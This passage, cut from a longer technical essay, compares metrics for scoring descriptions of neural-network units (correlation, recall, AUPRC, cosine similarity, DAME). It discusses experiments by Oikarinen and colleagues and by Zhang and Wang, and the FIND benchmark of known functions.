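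Correlation fell only to 0.940. About 12 percent of ImageNet's images show dogs, so for a perfect pug unit the label "dog" would have a correlation of only about 0.09. Correlation on top-and-random samples fell much further, from 0.999 to 0.437, as expected when the samples rarely include the false positives.

The mean activation difference can instead overrate labels that are too narrow, and it fell from 0.999 to 0.187. Oikarinen and colleagues compute it without dividing by the standard deviation. If a unit outputs 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else, the label "pug" gets a difference of 0.88, because the unit averages 1 on pugs and 0.12 on all other images. A less reliable unit that averages 0.8 on its own class would get at most 0.8 with its correct label, so it would rank below the dog unit labeled "pug".

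Recall also does well on the language models, where it beats IoU in both settings. Tokens, like ImageNet classes, don't include one another. Recall will look like a good metric on any network if the list of candidates has no general labels. CoSy's checks were even easier to pass, because they compared each class name with only one other, chosen at random.

### When a model supplies the labels

Most evaluations of hidden units can't use a dataset's labels, because the descriptions mention things nobody has annotated. In three settings, Oikarinen and colleagues instead had the image-and-text model SigLIP estimate how well each label fits each image. Correlation dropped in all three, with the largest drop, from 0.940 to 0.703, when the list included broader categories.

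AUPRC came first in all three settings, probably because it uses only the order in which a label ranks the images. If SigLIP's probabilities for one concept are all too low, the order stays the same and so does AUPRC. IoU rounds each probability to 0 or 1, so the same error could leave a label with no positives.

With the broader categories included, recall scored 0.576 using SigLIP's labels and only 0.083 using the dataset's, even though SigLIP's labels are worse. SigLIP may give very general words a low probability, since few captions describe a pug as an animal, let alone an organism. The general labels would then miss many of the unit's active images and no longer tie with the correct label. If so, recall's higher score comes from SigLIP's mistakes, and a better labelling model would lower it.

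Researchers already compute correlation using labels from a model. *DUNE* (2026), which proposes a way to separate the several things a single neuron responds to, uses one SigLIP2 model to choose a one-concept description for each unit. A different SigLIP2 model then estimates the concept's presence in held-out images, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's activations. The ranking results support this choice of metric, but they also suggest caution when comparing a general description with a specific one. Also reporting AUPRC would take almost no extra work, because it uses the same estimates and activations.

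### Adding one to every activation

Cosine similarity's second place depends on the units having a low average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues showed this by adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute units in the concept bottleneck model. This makes no functional difference, because the next layer's bias can offset a constant. In the paper's table, cosine similarity's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while those of the other metrics did not change. The paper's text instead reports a fall from 99.07 to 0.93 percent, but the conclusion is the same.

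The collapse follows from the formula. When the constant is large compared with the unit's variation, the activation vector is almost uniform, so its cosine similarity with a yes-or-no label approaches √f, where f is the share of images that fit the label. The labels then rank in nearly the same order for every unit, with the most common label first.

SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so their average activation is usually near zero, and cosine similarity and correlation should mostly agree. Neurons can have a high average activation, so correlation is the safer choice for them.

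### Combining the balanced accuracies

Some pairs of failing metrics pass the label tests when combined by their harmonic mean. Oikarinen and colleagues also ran six such combinations through the ranking experiment, on the ImageNet units with the broader categories included:

| Metric | Dataset's labels | SigLIP's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.746 | 0.616 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.861 | 0.647 |
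| Harmonic mean of the two | 0.889 | 0.704 |
| AUC | 0.714 | 0.693 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.812 | 0.544 |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 0.898 | 0.655 |
| Correlation | 0.940 | 0.703 |

Combining the two balanced accuracies works better than using either alone, with both sources of labels. With SigLIP's labels, the combination matches correlation. Combining AUC and inverse AUC also works better than using either alone with the dataset's labels, but it does worse than AUC alone with SigLIP's labels.

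The score for recall combined with inverse AUC is hard to explain. It was 0.889 with the dataset's labels but 0.008 with SigLIP's, although the two metrics separately scored 0.576 and 0.544 with SigLIP's. The combination is a harmonic mean, which always lies between its two parts, so the near-zero score may be a computational error. All of these results come from a single network. Oikarinen and colleagues call for a more thorough study before anyone relies on combined metrics, and there is little reason to use one when correlation is available.

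### Descriptions that reverse the order

A description can also identify the right inputs but be wrong about which of them activate the unit more strongly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested scoring methods on this error. They created 80 artificial language features, each with a rule that makes one kind of text activate it strongly, another kind moderately, and a third kind not at all. They gave each feature a correct description and a reversed one, which swapped the strong and moderate texts but was otherwise the same. If a feature responded strongly to "furious" and moderately to "annoyed", for example, the reversed description would be that it responds strongly to "annoyed" and moderately to "furious".

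Every method scored both descriptions on the same 18 sets of three texts. The table shows how many of the 80 correct descriptions scored strictly higher than their reversed versions, and the success rate if a tie counts as half a success, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Scoring method | Correct description wins | Success rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| DAME, Zhang and Wang's own method | 80 | 100% |
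| Predicting the strength in fixed steps | 67 | 88% |
| Yes-or-no detection | At most 22 | 58% |
| A second yes-or-no method | At most 22 | 31% |
| A version of fuzzing | At most 22 | 24% |

A judge limited to yes-or-no answers should give the same answers for both descriptions. If the true activations are 2, 1 and 0, the correct description predicts 2, 1 and 0, for a correlation of 1, and the reversed description predicts 1, 2 and 0, for a correlation of 0.5. With yes-or-no answers, both predictions become "active, active, inactive", and both correlations are 0.87.

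Ties would give a success rate of 50 percent, but two of the methods did much worse. With the second yes-or-no method, the reversed description won on 31 more features than the correct one, and with fuzzing it won on 41 more. The judge must have reacted to something other than which texts activate the feature, perhaps the wording of the descriptions.

DAME shows a judge three texts, from the low, middle and high parts of a feature's range, and asks the judge to order them. The score is the share of questions where the order is fully correct. The test also uses sets of three texts at three levels, so it closely resembles the task DAME was built for, and a perfect result is less impressive than it sounds. Predicting strength in fixed steps, as OpenAI's simulation does, already caught most of the reversals.

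The test also does not cover descriptions that are too broad. DAME could easily miss these, because only one text in each question comes from the low part of the range, and that text rarely fits a description that is slightly too broad.

On real features, it is harder to tell which method is right because nobody knows the correct descriptions. Zhang and Wang compared DAME with a yes-or-no test on the same features from two SAEs. DAME rated the descriptions of the features that account for the most activation as worse than the rest, by 11.8 and 9.5 percentage points, while the yes-or-no test found almost no gap. The choice of score therefore changes the conclusion, although Zhang and Wang had picked these two SAEs because DAME showed a gap.

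Correlation can detect a reversed description only if the description predicts how strongly each concept activates the unit. A concept vector that records only whether "dog or cat" applies is the same whichever animal activates the unit more. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted descriptions, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", do predict this difference.

### FIND, a benchmark of known functions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier and much larger collection of known functions, built to test the methods that write descriptions. It has over 2,000 small programs. Some work on numbers, some change strings of letters, and 275 imitate parts of a language model. Of these, 140 respond to words related to one concept, such as "road transport", and 60 respond to either of two concepts, like a neuron with two triggers. The describing method can run a program on any input but has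 no access to its code.

A language model judges each description by picking which of three examples fits it best. One example comes from the true function and two come from other functions chosen at random. The judge answers ten such questions per description, and guessing would score 0.33. Given the true descriptions, the judge picked correctly at least 95 percent of the time, and its scores for GPT-4's descriptions correlated at about 0.9 with those of human judges.

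This score isn't strict even when the true function is known, because a vague description is usually enough to rule out two unrelated examples, as in detection with random negatives. Suppose the function responds to road transport and the description is just "transport". Of the other 139 single concepts, about six concern travel by air, rail, water or space. If the wrong examples come from those 139, only about 8 percent of questions will include one that "transport" doesn't rule out.

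Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that vague descriptions can score well on the test, and their results show this. Some functions have an exception, such as one that gives a country's capital unless the country is in South America. GPT-4's descriptions almost never mentioned the exception, yet they scored slightly higher than its descriptions of functions without one. Only two of the ten questions concerned the exception, so a description that omitted it could still lead to eight correct answers. On string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82, but the code it wrote to reproduce the functions worked on all ten test inputs only 23 percent of the time.

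The alternative they tried was even more lenient. When GPT-4 compared descriptions directly with the true ones, it judged "transportation" and "road transportation" to be the same function. Because anyone can run a FIND function on any word, one could compute a stricter score by running the function on a long list of words, having a model predict the outputs from the description, and computing the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

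### Are hidden units like these?

People chose the function of every unit in the ranking experiment before training, for both the bird attributes and the class outputs. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that such units may differ systematically from hidden units, which learn their functions during training, and they trust these results less than those of the label tests, which included hidden layers.

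The experiment is easier than real use in at least two ways. The correct label is always on the list, whereas the best description of a hidden unit may not be. Also, few of the candidates are context labels. ImageNet gives each picture one class, so a picture labelled "boat" can't also be labelled "sea". The bird attributes are closer to real use, because a bird with brown wings often has a brown back too, and the metrics did worst on them.

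Of the ten settings, the CLIP directions are probably the most like hidden units, since nobody trained CLIP itself to detect bird attributes. Correlation still came first there, scoring 0.468, ahead of cosine similarity at 0.407 and IoU at 0.279. This suggests that correlation's lead may be more likely than its high scores to carry over to hidden units. The scores dropped partly because even the correct label fits the directions imperfectly, as they detect their attributes with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 97 percent for the concept bottleneck units.

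Artificial functions allow more control, but using them assumes that they resemble real units. Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of necessary but not sufficient abilities. Its functions also don't always match their names. For example, the "hiking" function gave an average output of only 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, for words that people associated with hiking.

Adding together the outputs of two unrelated class units, such as "pug" and "table lamp", would be an easy way to make the ranking experiment more realistic. This would create an image unit with two known triggers, like FIND's 60 functions for pairs of concepts. Precision would give "pug" and "pug or table lamp" the same score, while the correlation for "pug" alone would be about 0.71.
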